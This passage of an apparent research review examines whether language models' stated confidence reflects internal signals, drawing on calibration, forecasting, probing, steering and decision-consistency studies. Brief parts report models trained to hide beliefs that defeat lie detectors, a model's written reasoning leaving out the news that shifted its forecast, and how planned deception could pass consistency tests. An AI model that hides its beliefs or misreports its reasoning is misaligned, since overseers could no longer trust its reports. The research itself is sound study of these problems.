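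*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions, though only 57% were right. Jon-Paul Cacioli tried to correct this by training the model on confidence targets. The model answered 2,000 other questions ten times each, and the number of correct answers set the target for each question, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The preregistered plan was to train only on questions where the model's most common answer was correct. Nearly all the remaining targets were high, so the model learned to write 95% even more often, and its AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51.

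Cacioli then trained the model on all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the registered plan, and the AUROC rose to 0.77. A second model, trained on the same targets in shuffled order, stayed at chance. But the first model almost always gave a probability of either 5% or 95%. Answers it rated 95% were right 77% of the time, and those it rated 5% were right 22% of the time. Anyone who knew those rates could correct the stated probabilities, but only for similar questions. On a different test, MMLU, the AUROC was 0.62. The training also lowered the model's accuracy on trivia to 50%.

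A model that states nearly the same probability for every answer can look well calibrated on easy questions, as one of Damani and colleagues' models did. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, asked a model with two billion parameters to name the food in 100 photographs. It got 99 right and stated about 90% each time, a gap of only nine points. When Ferdous severely darkened the photographs, accuracy fell to 22%, but the model still stated 87%. Under most conditions, the model's token probabilities identified errors better than its stated probabilities did. With strong glare, for example, their AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.69 for the stated probabilities. Neither identified errors well in the darkest photographs.

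### How the method changes the result

Asking for the probability differently can remove most of the overconfidence. Wang and colleagues asked models either for an answer and one probability, or for a probability for every option, adding up to 100%. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, GPT-4.1 had a calibration error of 0.172 with a single probability and 0.045 with the full set. Its accuracy was about 80% either way. They argue that a model has to consider the alternatives before it can divide up the total. On easier medical questions, however, the error rose from 0.053 to 0.073. Michael and colleagues also asked for a probability for every option on their multiple-choice questions, so part of the apparent progress since 2023 may come from better ways of asking rather than better models.

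Comparisons between stated and token probabilities are even more fragile. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* tests five open models on four sets of questions, making 20 combinations. For each question, the model's answer, its stated probability and the mark for correctness stay fixed. Only the text before the answer changes when the researchers read the answer's token probability. That text is either the question alone or the original prompt, which asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct.

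The average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, for the same answers. Most of the difference came from the instructions in the prompt. A likely reason is that a chatbot given only a question tends to begin with a full sentence, so "Fincher" is an improbable first word even if the model would eventually name Fincher. The ranking of the answers by token probability also changed. The AUROC of the token probabilities rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while that of the stated probabilities was 0.702 in both cases. Stated probabilities therefore appear better than token probabilities at spotting errors when researchers use the bare question, but worse when they use the original prompt.

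Stated probabilities also depend on which answer the model is asked to rate. When asked only for the probability of a supplied answer, the models rated a correct answer just 5.6 points higher than a plausible wrong one, and in 46% of pairs they gave both the same figure. Replacing one accepted form of a correct answer with the form used by the dataset raised the figure by 11.4 points. The models also gave slightly higher probabilities to their own wrong answers than to other models' wrong answers, even though they weren't told which were their own.

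The paper turns these findings into a checklist for studies that compare the two kinds of confidence.

| Choice | What to report |
|---|---|
| Producing the answer | The prompt and sampling settings |
| Answer scored | Whether the token probability and the correctness mark both concern the model's own answer |
| Reading the token probability | The full text before the answer, and where the answer starts |
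| Longer answers | How the probabilities of several tokens become one figure |
| Marking | The rule for correctness and the answer format |
| Metrics | A ranking measure such as AUROC as well as the calibration error |
| Calibration error | The formula and the bins |
| Statistical uncertainty | Intervals for the difference, naming a winner only where they exclude zero |
| Supplied answers | Their source and exact wording |

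Some choices of method affect the difference between the two calibration errors much more than others. Changing the text before the answer moved the difference by 0.287 on average. Switching to a stricter marking rule moved it by 0.181 when the token probabilities came from the bare question, but by only 0.005 when they came from the original prompt. Changing the formula for the calibration error never moved it by more than 0.027 on average.

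*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison, covering 30 open models and ten tasks. In eight of the tasks, the model chose from a fixed set of answers and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The correlation between this rating and the token probability of the chosen answer averaged 0.135 across individual questions, so each is a very weak predictor of the other. The correlation between averages for each combination of model, task and prompt was higher, at 0.48, so someone who saw only those averages could overestimate the link on individual questions. The link is weak partly because many models wrote 8, 9 or 10 almost regardless of the question.

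Zhang and colleagues also compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with versions trained to follow instructions. The calibration error of the stated probabilities was 0.191 for the base models and 0.287 for the trained ones. The training may not account for the whole difference, because the prompts also differed: base models need worked examples to produce the right format. Ramsey worried that offering a bet could disturb the belief it was meant to measure. Asking a model for a confidence rating raises a similar worry, but when Zhang and colleagues removed the request, accuracy did not change and the token probabilities hardly moved.

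### Counting answers instead of asking

How often a base model repeats an answer can closely match how likely that answer is to be right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having models answer each open-ended question many times and grouping the answers by meaning, so that "David Fincher" and "It was Fincher" counted as one. When a calibrated model gives its most common answer in about 60% of runs, that answer is right about 60% of the time. Base models came close to this, although nobody had trained them to judge whole answers.

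They explain it by what pretraining rewards. Suppose a model's most common answers came up in 60% of runs but matched the training text only 40% of the time. Moving some probability away from those answers would improve its predictions. If the model can tell, before it writes the first word, how its answers are likely to be spread, it can make that adjustment, and training should already have produced it. Calibration should therefore fail when a model can't foresee its own answer. In their experiments, it failed when the model reasoned in writing first, and also after training to follow instructions. Training that rewards the most likely answer can cause the second failure, as in Wagner and Abend's coin example.

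This may also help explain Tian and colleagues' 2023 result. Their chatbots had been through the kind of training that makes agreement between sampled answers a less reliable guide to accuracy, so stated probabilities could be more reliable by comparison without being especially good. Nakkiran and colleagues studied only agreement between answers, and a base model whose answers are spread in the right proportions might still state a poor probability when asked for one.

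### Forecasts of future events

Models can't have memorised the answers when they forecast events before the outcomes are known. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes several claims of human-level forecasting that rest on past events, where search results may have revealed the outcome. Live tournaments avoid this problem.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. It uses Brier scores, where lower is better, and adjusts them for difficulty because the humans and the newest models answered different questions. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, while the superforecasters scored 0.081. A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet,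 released in October 2024, and 0.102 for a preview of Grok 4.20 a year later. The superforecasters were still 0.017 ahead of the best models.

In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the institute reported that by July 2026 systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024 and come from people working largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and update their forecasts. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges that the old baseline is a weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

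Another objection is that a model can do well on some ForecastBench questions by repeating a number from its prompt. These questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench as of 11 August 2026. Of those with enough settled market questions to test, 442 had scored worse than the market price and none had reliably beaten it. The superforecasters hadn't either.

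The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a different contest, in which ten of its best human forecasters, the Pros, compete with bots that can't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus's own bots get a summary of the news, write out how the event might or might not happen, and finish with a line such as "Probability: 35%". On the contest's head-to-head scale, zero means the two sides did equally well. A team of the ten best bots scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer, which is far too close to zero to show which side did better. In November 2026, the writer Scott Alexander said in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions.

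These results reflect the performance of whole systems more than the accuracy of single stated probabilities. The Metaculus team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts, and the bot that won in spring 2026 combined the results of several runs. None of Metaculus's own bots, which all used the same simple prompt, finished in the top ten that season.

A high rank in a tournament also doesn't show that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Suppose a forecaster says 90% for half of the questions and 10% for the rest, and the events happen 80% and 20% of the time. These forecasts are ten points too extreme, but their Brier score is 0.17. Saying 50% every time would be perfectly calibrated on the same questions but get a worse score of 0.25. A forecaster can therefore place well despite the kind of overconfidence that *What LLM Forecasters Know but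 Don't Say* found. Developers can also improve calibration afterwards by fitting a correction to past outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that one system beat the human crowd only after such a correction, which the crowd's forecasts did not receive.

### What a good match establishes

If a model's stated probabilities match outcomes and vary from case to case, they carry information about what is true. Someone deciding which answers to check needs little more than that. But the match doesn't show what in the model the probabilities measure, or whether they measure anything that existed before the question was asked.

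A reasoning model that does well on LifeEval might remember the life tables and add up the chances of death for each year in the range. It would then be calculating its "34%" after receiving the question, and nothing in the model need have had the value 0.34 before that. A forecasting model that copies a market price from its prompt does report a quantity that existed before the question, but that quantity is the traders' opinion.

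A stated probability can also be poorly calibrated and still measure something inside the model. Suppose some quantity inside Gemma was about 0.77 whenever the model wrote 95% and about 0.22 whenever it wrote 5%, and changing the quantity changed the stated figure. The stated probabilities would be too extreme and badly calibrated, but they would still be a crude, two-value measurement of that quantity.

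## What happens inside a model when it states a probability?

With an openly released model, researchers can check directly whether a stated probability depends on some quantity in the network. The network processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can train small classifiers, called probes, on these activations, but probes show only that information is present. To test whether the network uses that information, researchers can change the activations during a run and see how the output changes. In steering, they add a chosen pattern to the activations, and in patching, they copy in activations from another run.

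### A signal stored before the request

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested two hypotheses. The first is that a model computes its confidence only when asked, by looking back at the question and the answer. The second is that it assesses the answer while producing it, stores the result, and retrieves it if asked.

The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, ran most of their experiments on Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 62 layers, using trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, the answer Gemma had given earlier, a line break, and then instructions to choose one of ten levels of confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It ended with the word "Confidence" and a colon. A token's activations can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so the activations at the line break can't reflect the instructions that follow.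 If they already contain a signal that affects the chosen level, Gemma computed that signal before it was asked for its confidence. The prompt began by introducing an answer the model had given before, which may hint that an assessment is coming, but nothing before the line break mentioned confidence.

To make a steering pattern, the researchers averaged the activations for 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 it had rated "No chance". Adding the pattern at the line break raised the stated confidence, and subtracting the pattern lowered it. The effect was strongest at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon, where the network outputs the confidence level, worked best at layers 30 to 35. This fits a signal that forms at the line break and reaches the colon in later layers. Steering had no effect at the token just after the line break.

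The patching experiment used answers with high stated confidence and replaced the answer's words with an uninformative average. Gemma's confidence dropped to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations in layer 25 at the line break alone brought back 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring them at the next token brought back none.

The activations at the line break might still represent the answer, say "David Fincher", rather than confidence in it. To test this, the researchers took 400 answers with high stated confidence and replaced the activations at the line break with those from a different question, which Gemma had answered with low confidence. The stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. To control for the disruption that activations from any other question cause, they also swapped in activations from other high-confidence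 answers, and the stated confidence fell less. Giving low-confidence answers the activations from high-confidence ones raised their stated confidence. The effects peaked at layer 26.

Finally, Kumaran and colleagues cut connections that carry information from one token to another, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Cutting the final colon off from the question and answer changed the digit in about 10% of cases, no more than cutting it off from an unimportant token. Cutting it off from the line break changed the digit in about 21%. With the longer prompt, cutting the direct connection between the colon and the line break had no effect, probably because the signal also travels through the instructions in between. They therefore describe storage as the main route to the stated figure, but not necessarily the only one.

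### What the stored signal represents

The line break appears to store more than a summary of the answer's token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues computed six such summaries, including the average and the lowest. Together they explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. They conclude that the signal is a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

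A richer signal is not necessarily more accurate. Gemma's average token probability separated its right answers from its wrong ones slightly better than its stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71. Some of the extra 38% could therefore come from factors that affect Gemma's stated confidence but have little to do with whether its answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) interprets the signal as readiness to commit to the answer.

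Whatever the signal represents, it at least partly meets two requirements of a measurement. It exists before anyone asks for a figure, and changing it changes the figure. But it forms only once the answer is complete. Steering at the colon just before the answer, where the network predicts the answer's first word, had no effect on stated confidence. So the experiments don't show that Gemma had a degree of belief about who directed *Fight Club* before someone asked about the film.

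The results replicated fairly well in two other models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small. In Magistral, which reasons in writing before it answers, patching and swapping at the line break worked as before, but wiping out the signal there made no difference. The written reasoning contained much of the same information, and the model could apparently use that instead.

### Better-calibrated figures from the activations

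A stated probability can depend on an internal signal and still misrepresent the information in the network, as with the forecasting model whose probe was better calibrated than its stated probabilities. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* tested that model and two others. Each model answered open-ended questions about future events, such as where a court hearing will take place, and stated the probability that its answer was right. The probes predicted whether each answer was correct.

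| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.758 | 0.756 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.691 | 0.783 | 0.255 | 0.102 |

When Eternis-Forecaster 8B, the model trained for forecasting, stated about 93%, it was right 70% of the time. When it stated about 75%, it was right 44% of the time. The researchers call such overconfidence "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". But this model's stated figures separated right answers from wrong ones as well as the probe did, so they resemble readings from a thermometer whose degree marks are in the wrong places. GLM-4.5-Air's probe separated right from wrong answers better than its stated figures did, so those figures left out more of what the probe detected. GLM-4.7-Flash's probe also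 did better than its stated figures, but that advantage was no longer clear once the researchers dropped cases in which the reasoning had already revealed the answer.

In one respect, the stated figures behaved as a measurement should. When the researchers raised the sampling temperature of Eternis-Forecaster 8B from 0.2 to 2.0, the share of runs that agreed on an answer fell from 66% to 30%, but average stated confidence stayed near 50%. Accuracy also barely changed over most of that range, so stated confidence should not have fallen with agreement, although it was about 13 points too high throughout.

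### Forecasts that precede the reasoning

In a larger version of the forecasting model, with 32 billion parameters, most of what determined the stated probability was in place when the model finished reading the prompt. The researchers tested this by closing the model's reasoning section before it had written anything, which made it answer at once. On 67% of questions, it gave the same answer as it usually gave after reasoning. Its stated confidence was also nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across questions. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. The stated probability could still reflect a general estimate of how hard such questions are, rather than an assessment of the particular answer.

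The written reasoning can also leave out what moved the forecast. The researchers removed one news article at a time from the 8B model's prompts, for 1,303 removals in all. In 460 cases, the stated probability moved by more than five percentage points. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it does between repeated runs of the same prompt, so a user comparing the explanations would have had no sign that the article mattered. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 79% of those 107 cases.

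Those counts are approximate. Each stated probability was an average over only three runs, so chance may account for some of the shifts. A measure based on shared words can also miss a change to one important sentence. The model cited evidence much more often when the researchers had added it. When they inserted a misleading article, the model adopted its claim and cited the article on 81% of questions, and adopted the claim without mentioning the article on only 2.5%.

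### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the source of the mismatch between accuracy and stated confidence in how networks encode the two. They studied three families of models with seven to eight billion parameters. They used simple probes, which multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. One probe predicted how often a model would get a question right in 50 attempts. In Qwen2.5-7B, its output correlated at 0.80 with the real success rate, even though the prompt didn't mention confidence. Another probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked to rate a question without solving it.

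The two directions were almost unrelated. The cosine between them, which would be 1 if they coincided and 0 if they were at right angles, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Comparing only one pair of directions could miss a broader overlap, so Miao and Ungar also found the ten directions that best predicted success and removed them from the activations. The confidence probe still kept at least 96% of its predictive power. Miao and Ungar conclude that miscalibration is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit".

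They then steered the models' stated confidence. On maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence was 45% without steering and ranged from 18% to 86% with it, depending on the steering strength. To find the steering direction, they gave the model the same question with different notes, such as one telling it to consider itself "extremely uncertain" about its mathematical abilities. They compared activations between versions of the same question, which removes the effect of the question's difficulty. The steering therefore shows that a direction linked to instructed caution can control the stated figure, but not what normally makes a model more confident about one question than another.

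The wording of the request also affected the relation between accuracy and confidence. Miao and Ungar computed another pair of directions, one by comparing confident with unconfident cases and the other by comparing successful with unsuccessful ones. The cosine between them was as high as +0.26 when the model only had to rate its confidence, but as low as −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem. They suggest that reasoning about the problem contaminates the confidence signal. However, their prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The change must therefore come from the wording itself or from preparation for the task.

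Such a sharp separation may not be typical of larger models or of models trained to forecast. The figures stated by Gemma 3 27B and Eternis-Forecaster 8B both distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well. The separation does fit the results in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* for general-purpose models with three to nine billion parameters. In those models, probes reached an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence performed close to chance.

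### Circuits that raise the figure

Stated confidence may also be too high because part of the network pushes it up. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) searched two models with three billion parameters for a circuit (a small set of components and connections) that does this. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence from 0 to 99. When a model was confident in a wrong answer, the researchers replaced that answer in the transcript with the correct one. They kept the cases where this sharply lowered the model's preference for high figures, and traced which connections accounted for the difference.

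Removing fewer than 0.6% of the connections, mainly in the middle and late layers, eliminated between 74% and 79% of the preference for high figures over low ones. The researchers found most of the same components when they used different sets of questions, and they found a similar circuit in a model with seven billion parameters.

The circuit hardly responds to whether an answer is true. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, one model answered "architect". Zhao and colleagues replaced answers like this with the truth ("politician"), a plausible error ("priest") or something absurd ("board game"). The preference for high figures dropped by an average of 8.5 points on their scale with the truth, 7.7 with a plausible error and 8.7 with an absurd answer. The circuit seems to add confidence to the model's own answer, right or wrong. But they chose cases in which the correct answer lowered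 the preference for high figures. In other cases it raised that preference, and the main components responsible were entirely different, so some parts of the network may be more sensitive to the truth.

Steering against the circuit cut the calibration error, in one case from 0.570 to 0.020. But lower stated probabilities are not necessarily more informative. On one set of questions drawn from Google searches, both models were right only about 20% of the time, so stating 20% for every answer would give a Brier score of about 0.16. With the best steering, the two models scored 0.159 and 0.199. Almost all of the improvement on these questions could have come from lowering all the stated probabilities.

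If these circuits work alongside a stored signal like Gemma's, the stated figure would start from an assessment of the answer, and the circuits would then raise it. Nobody has shown both in the same model. Users could correct for a constant upward bias, but one that varied with the question or its wording would be harder to remove.

### What a probe adds

Much of the evidence for distortion compares stated figures with probes, which researchers train on thousands of answers already marked right or wrong. A network's activations might encode that a question is about an obscure film, and the probe could learn from the marked answers that the model usually gets such questions wrong. The network would contain the information that the film is obscure, but the conclusion that the answer is probably wrong would come from the marked answers.

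*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) argues that correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, which a model need not represent. In its tests, activations improved the prediction of correctness by at most about three percentage points over the best prediction from prompt features. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar comparison, in which question features and token probabilities together gave an AUROC of 0.681 and activations alone gave 0.683. Adding activations to the question features and token probabilities raised the AUROC by about 0.05.

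The same paper paired right and wrong attempts at the same question, so that differences in question difficulty couldn't help tell them apart. Predictions based on question features and token probabilities picked the right attempt in 52% of pairs, and adding activations raised this to 69%. Even the higher figure may not reflect an assessment of correctness. In another set of pairs, the right attempt reached its final answer later than the wrong one 78% of the time, so a probe could do well by detecting how close the model was to finishing.

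Good calibration is especially weak evidence of a hidden, accurate figure, because fitting to marked answers can produce it. Zhao and colleagues applied Platt scaling, a simple correction fitted to stated figures and marked answers, to one model's stated confidence. The calibration error fell from 0.568 to 0.008 without any use of the network's activations. A fair comparison would therefore fit the stated figures to marked answers, as is done for the probe. The forecasting researchers did this for a model trained to state its confidence on maths problems. The corrected figures had a calibration error of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143, but the probe still separated right answers from wrong ones better than any alternative they tried. This is stronger evidence that the activations contain extra information, because AUROC, which measures that separation, can't be improved by a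 correction that keeps the answers in the same order.

Another way to test whether a model can use the information a probe finds in its activations is to train the model to state the probe's figure. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compared this with training a model to state its measured success rate on each question. The measured rates were closer to the truth, but a model trained on the probe's ordering of the answers reproduced its targets more closely and was better calibrated. The paper's explanation is that the probe's figures contain only what the activations already encode, so a model can learn a general rule for producing them, but it can only memorise anything else in the measured rates question by question. This supports the view that usable information is present before this training. It also means that the training created, or at least strengthened, the link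 between that information and the stated figure.

None of this shows that a probe measures what a model believes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight probes designed to catch false statements, and many of them failed on models that were playing characters such as conspiracy theorists. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) used 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they wrote. Detectors based on activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models told to lie, and Cooney concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

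### Whether the model has privileged access

People can often tell how sure they are without studying their own behaviour from the outside. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a test for whether a language model can do the same. To pass, the model must report on its own state better than another model that has the same outside information.

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, used 270 questions to test whether a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 reads its confidence from a hidden state or works it out by exploring possible answers in writing. On factual questions, the AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.66 without reasoning to 0.84 with about 220 tokens of reasoning. Accuracy rose only from 51% to 53%, so reasoning improved the confidence figures far more than the answers.

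Podolak and Verma then gave the reasoning, without the final answer or confidence, to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, had it predict the answer, and used the spread of its predictions to measure uncertainty. When the reasoning was about 3,400 tokens long, this measure identified DeepSeek's errors with an AUROC of 0.841, almost the same as the 0.851 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence. They conclude that DeepSeek cannot directly access its own uncertainty and has to bring it out in text.

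The first half of that conclusion overstates the evidence. Poor figures without reasoning show only that the model didn't state useful information, and probes have found such information inside other models whose stated confidence was close to chance. The two models' figures were about equally reliable, but their correlation was only 0.57, so they weren't interchangeable. DeepSeek also wrote the reasoning itself, so if an internal signal leads it to write "wait" or try another answer, the reader gets that signal indirectly. The experiment does show that someone with the full reasoning may gain little from DeepSeek's stated figure.

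Other comparisons have mostly found that a model predicts its own behaviour no better than another model does. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained two similarly sized models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to predict which answers would be right. Given the questions and answers, Qwen predicted Llama's mistakes better than Llama did. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models to predict how their own behaviour would change if a prompt were different, and a different model trained on the same examples predicted those changes just as well.

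These results weaken the case for asking the model itself when another model could judge the answer equally well. They are still consistent with the evidence that a stated figure can depend on an internal signal, just as a thermometer responds to the temperature even if a neighbour who has been outside can guess its reading.

A model may still have some private information about whether it will answer correctly. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict this from the question alone, using either the model's own activations or those of a different model reading the same question. Across full sets of questions, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so a second model's activations could reveal the first one's mistakes because the two tended to make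 the same ones. When the researchers tested the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong, the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in maths. They suggest that the difference reflects what each model has in memory. They didn't ask the models for confidence figures, so it remains open whether a stated probability would draw on that private information.

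## Do a model's decisions follow its stated probability?

In experiments on Gemma, researchers found an internal signal that affects the confidence it states. If a model's stated confidence reports a belief, that belief should also guide its decisions. Someone who is 70% sure of rain will say so, take an umbrella and refuse an even bet on dry weather. If a model's decisions bear no relation to the probability it states, the number may be just the kind of text that training taught it to write after such a question. Researchers can compare stated probabilities with decisions in any model they can query, including closed models whose activations they can't see.

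A model's decisions are hard to check against its stated probability because they depend on preferences as well as beliefs. A doctor who orders a scan for a patient with a 5% chance of a tumour may be overestimating the risk, or may think missing a tumour is far worse than doing an unnecessary scan. Economists get round this problem in studies of people by paying them, but payment may not influence a model. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for tests that a reported belief should pass whatever the model's preferences are.

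### Two conditions on a reported belief

Yamin and colleagues consider an agent who doesn't know whether a patient is ill. The agent believes to degree p that the patient is ill, and each action a has a utility u in either case. The expected utility of an action is

EU(a) = p × u(a, ill) + (1 − p) × u(a, healthy)

A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Yamin and colleagues ask for less. Their agent takes each action with some probability q_a, and these probabilities maximize

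Σ_a q_a × EU(a) − C(q)

C is a penalty that can make the agent choose partly at random or keep it close to a default behaviour. The second possibility suits chatbots, because developers often penalize them in training for drifting too far from an earlier version. The utilities can depend on whether the patient is ill, but not on other details of the case. Otherwise one could explain any behaviour by supposing that the agent preferred that action in that particular case.

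If the stated probability is the agent's p, the details of the case affect the action only through that probability. An observer who knows the stated probability should then learn nothing more from the action about whether the patient is ill. This condition is called sufficiency. The table shows two imaginary models that each see 200 patients.

| Stated probability | Decision | Patients | Actually ill, Model X | Actually ill, Model Y |
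|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Diagnose illness | 20 | 6 (30%) | 14 (70%) |
| 30% | Don't diagnose | 80 | 24 (30%) | 16 (20%) |
| 70% | Diagnose illness | 80 | 56 (70%) | 64 (80%) |
| 70% | Don't diagnose | 20 | 14 (70%) | 6 (30%) |

Both models are perfectly calibrated, since 30 of the 100 patients given a 30% probability are ill, as are 70 of the 100 given 70%. Model X's stated probability is sufficient. Model Y's isn't, because among patients with the same stated probability, those it diagnoses as ill are ill far more often than the others. Its diagnoses must draw on information that its stated probabilities leave out.

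A model that decided every diagnosis by coin toss would also satisfy sufficiency, since its decisions would carry no information. Yamin and colleagues therefore add a condition called monotonicity, which requires that as the stated probability rises, choices shift towards actions that are worth more if the patient is ill. Both models in the table meet this condition, diagnosing 20% of patients at the lower stated probability and 80% at the higher.

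With a third option, such as deferring to someone else, it is less obvious how choices should shift as the stated probability rises. For each action a, let q_a be the share of cases in which the model takes it, and let d_a be its utility when the patient is ill minus its utility when the patient is healthy. The sum Σ_a q_a × d_a must never fall as the stated probability rises. Suppose d is 1 for diagnosing, 0.6 for deferring and 0 for not diagnosing. If a model takes these actions in 20%, 30% and 50% of cases at one stated probability, the sum is 0.38. If the shares are 60%, 30% and 10% at a higher probability, the sum is 0.78, so the choices have shifted in the right direction. Researchers don't know a model's real values of d, so they search for any values that make the sum rise throughout. If none exist, no agent of this kind could hold the stated probabilities as beliefs and choose as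 the model did.

### Medical decisions

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1, and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks. Two tasks used real records of heart disease and diabetes, and two used a specialist's probability models of fever and crying in children. For each task they drew 200 cases and repeated each one five times. In one conversation the model gave the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate conversation, with no record of that figure, it received the same evidence and could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

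All 16 pairs of model and task failed a statistical test of sufficiency. To see how much this mattered, the researchers trained one program to predict illness from the stated probability alone and another from the stated probability and the decision. They then compared the programs' squared errors on new cases.

| Model setting | Average reduction in error from adding the decision | Tasks with clearly monotone choices |
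|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

The decision clearly improved the predictions in only eight of the 16 pairs. The improvement was larger than average on one task, heart disease, where adding the decision reduced the error by 10% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and by 22% for DeepSeek R1. Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not restore sufficiency, which is unsurprising because changing every 70% to 60% adds no information about which of those patients are ill.

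The stated probability and the decision can have the same source even when sufficiency fails. A model might have a degree of belief of 0.68 for one patient and 0.72 for another, round both to 70%, and diagnose only the second. Its belief might also vary between conversations, so that the number and the decision reflect slightly different assessments. In either case, the decision would provide information beyond the stated probability, even though the number was an honest, imprecise report.

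Nine of the 16 pairs clearly passed the monotonicity test. In six others, the results were consistent with choices that never shifted the wrong way but may not have shifted at every step. One pair, Llama 4 Scout on fever, violated monotonicity. So decisions usually moved in the same direction as the stated probability, but it did not account for everything that influenced them. A model that did well on these tests could still give probabilities that disagreed with one another on a separate check based on the law of iterated expectation.

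Even a model that passed both tests perfectly might not hold the belief it reports. Yamin and colleagues prove that passing makes a model indistinguishable, on the cases tested, from some near-rational agent that does hold it. Savage's theorem has the same limit, since it shows only that people choose as if they had certain probabilities. A model capable of planned deception could report a false probability of illness and make every decision to match. Yamin and colleagues therefore describe passing as closer to failing to falsify the report than to proving belief.

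### One belief behind sixteen answers

If a stated probability is an imprecise reading of a belief, researchers can try to estimate the belief from many outputs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* did this for nine models in three domains. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. Each domain had 500 cases, and each model answered 16 questions about every case.

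Three questions asked how likely the thing was: as a number, on a five-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice among five ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision, and 12 of these came in matched sets of three. In one set for kidney disease, the model had to decide whether to

- screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 33.3%
- screen the patient, given that missing a case costs twice as much as screening a healthy person
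- accept a bet that gains two points if the patient is ill and loses one point if not.

An agent that cares only about average results should say yes to all three whenever its probability is above one third. The other sets had cut-offs of 20%, 10% and 5%.

The paper then assumes that each case has a single hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, and that the chance of a "yes" to decision j depends on z as follows:

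log odds of "yes" = α_j + β_j × log odds of z

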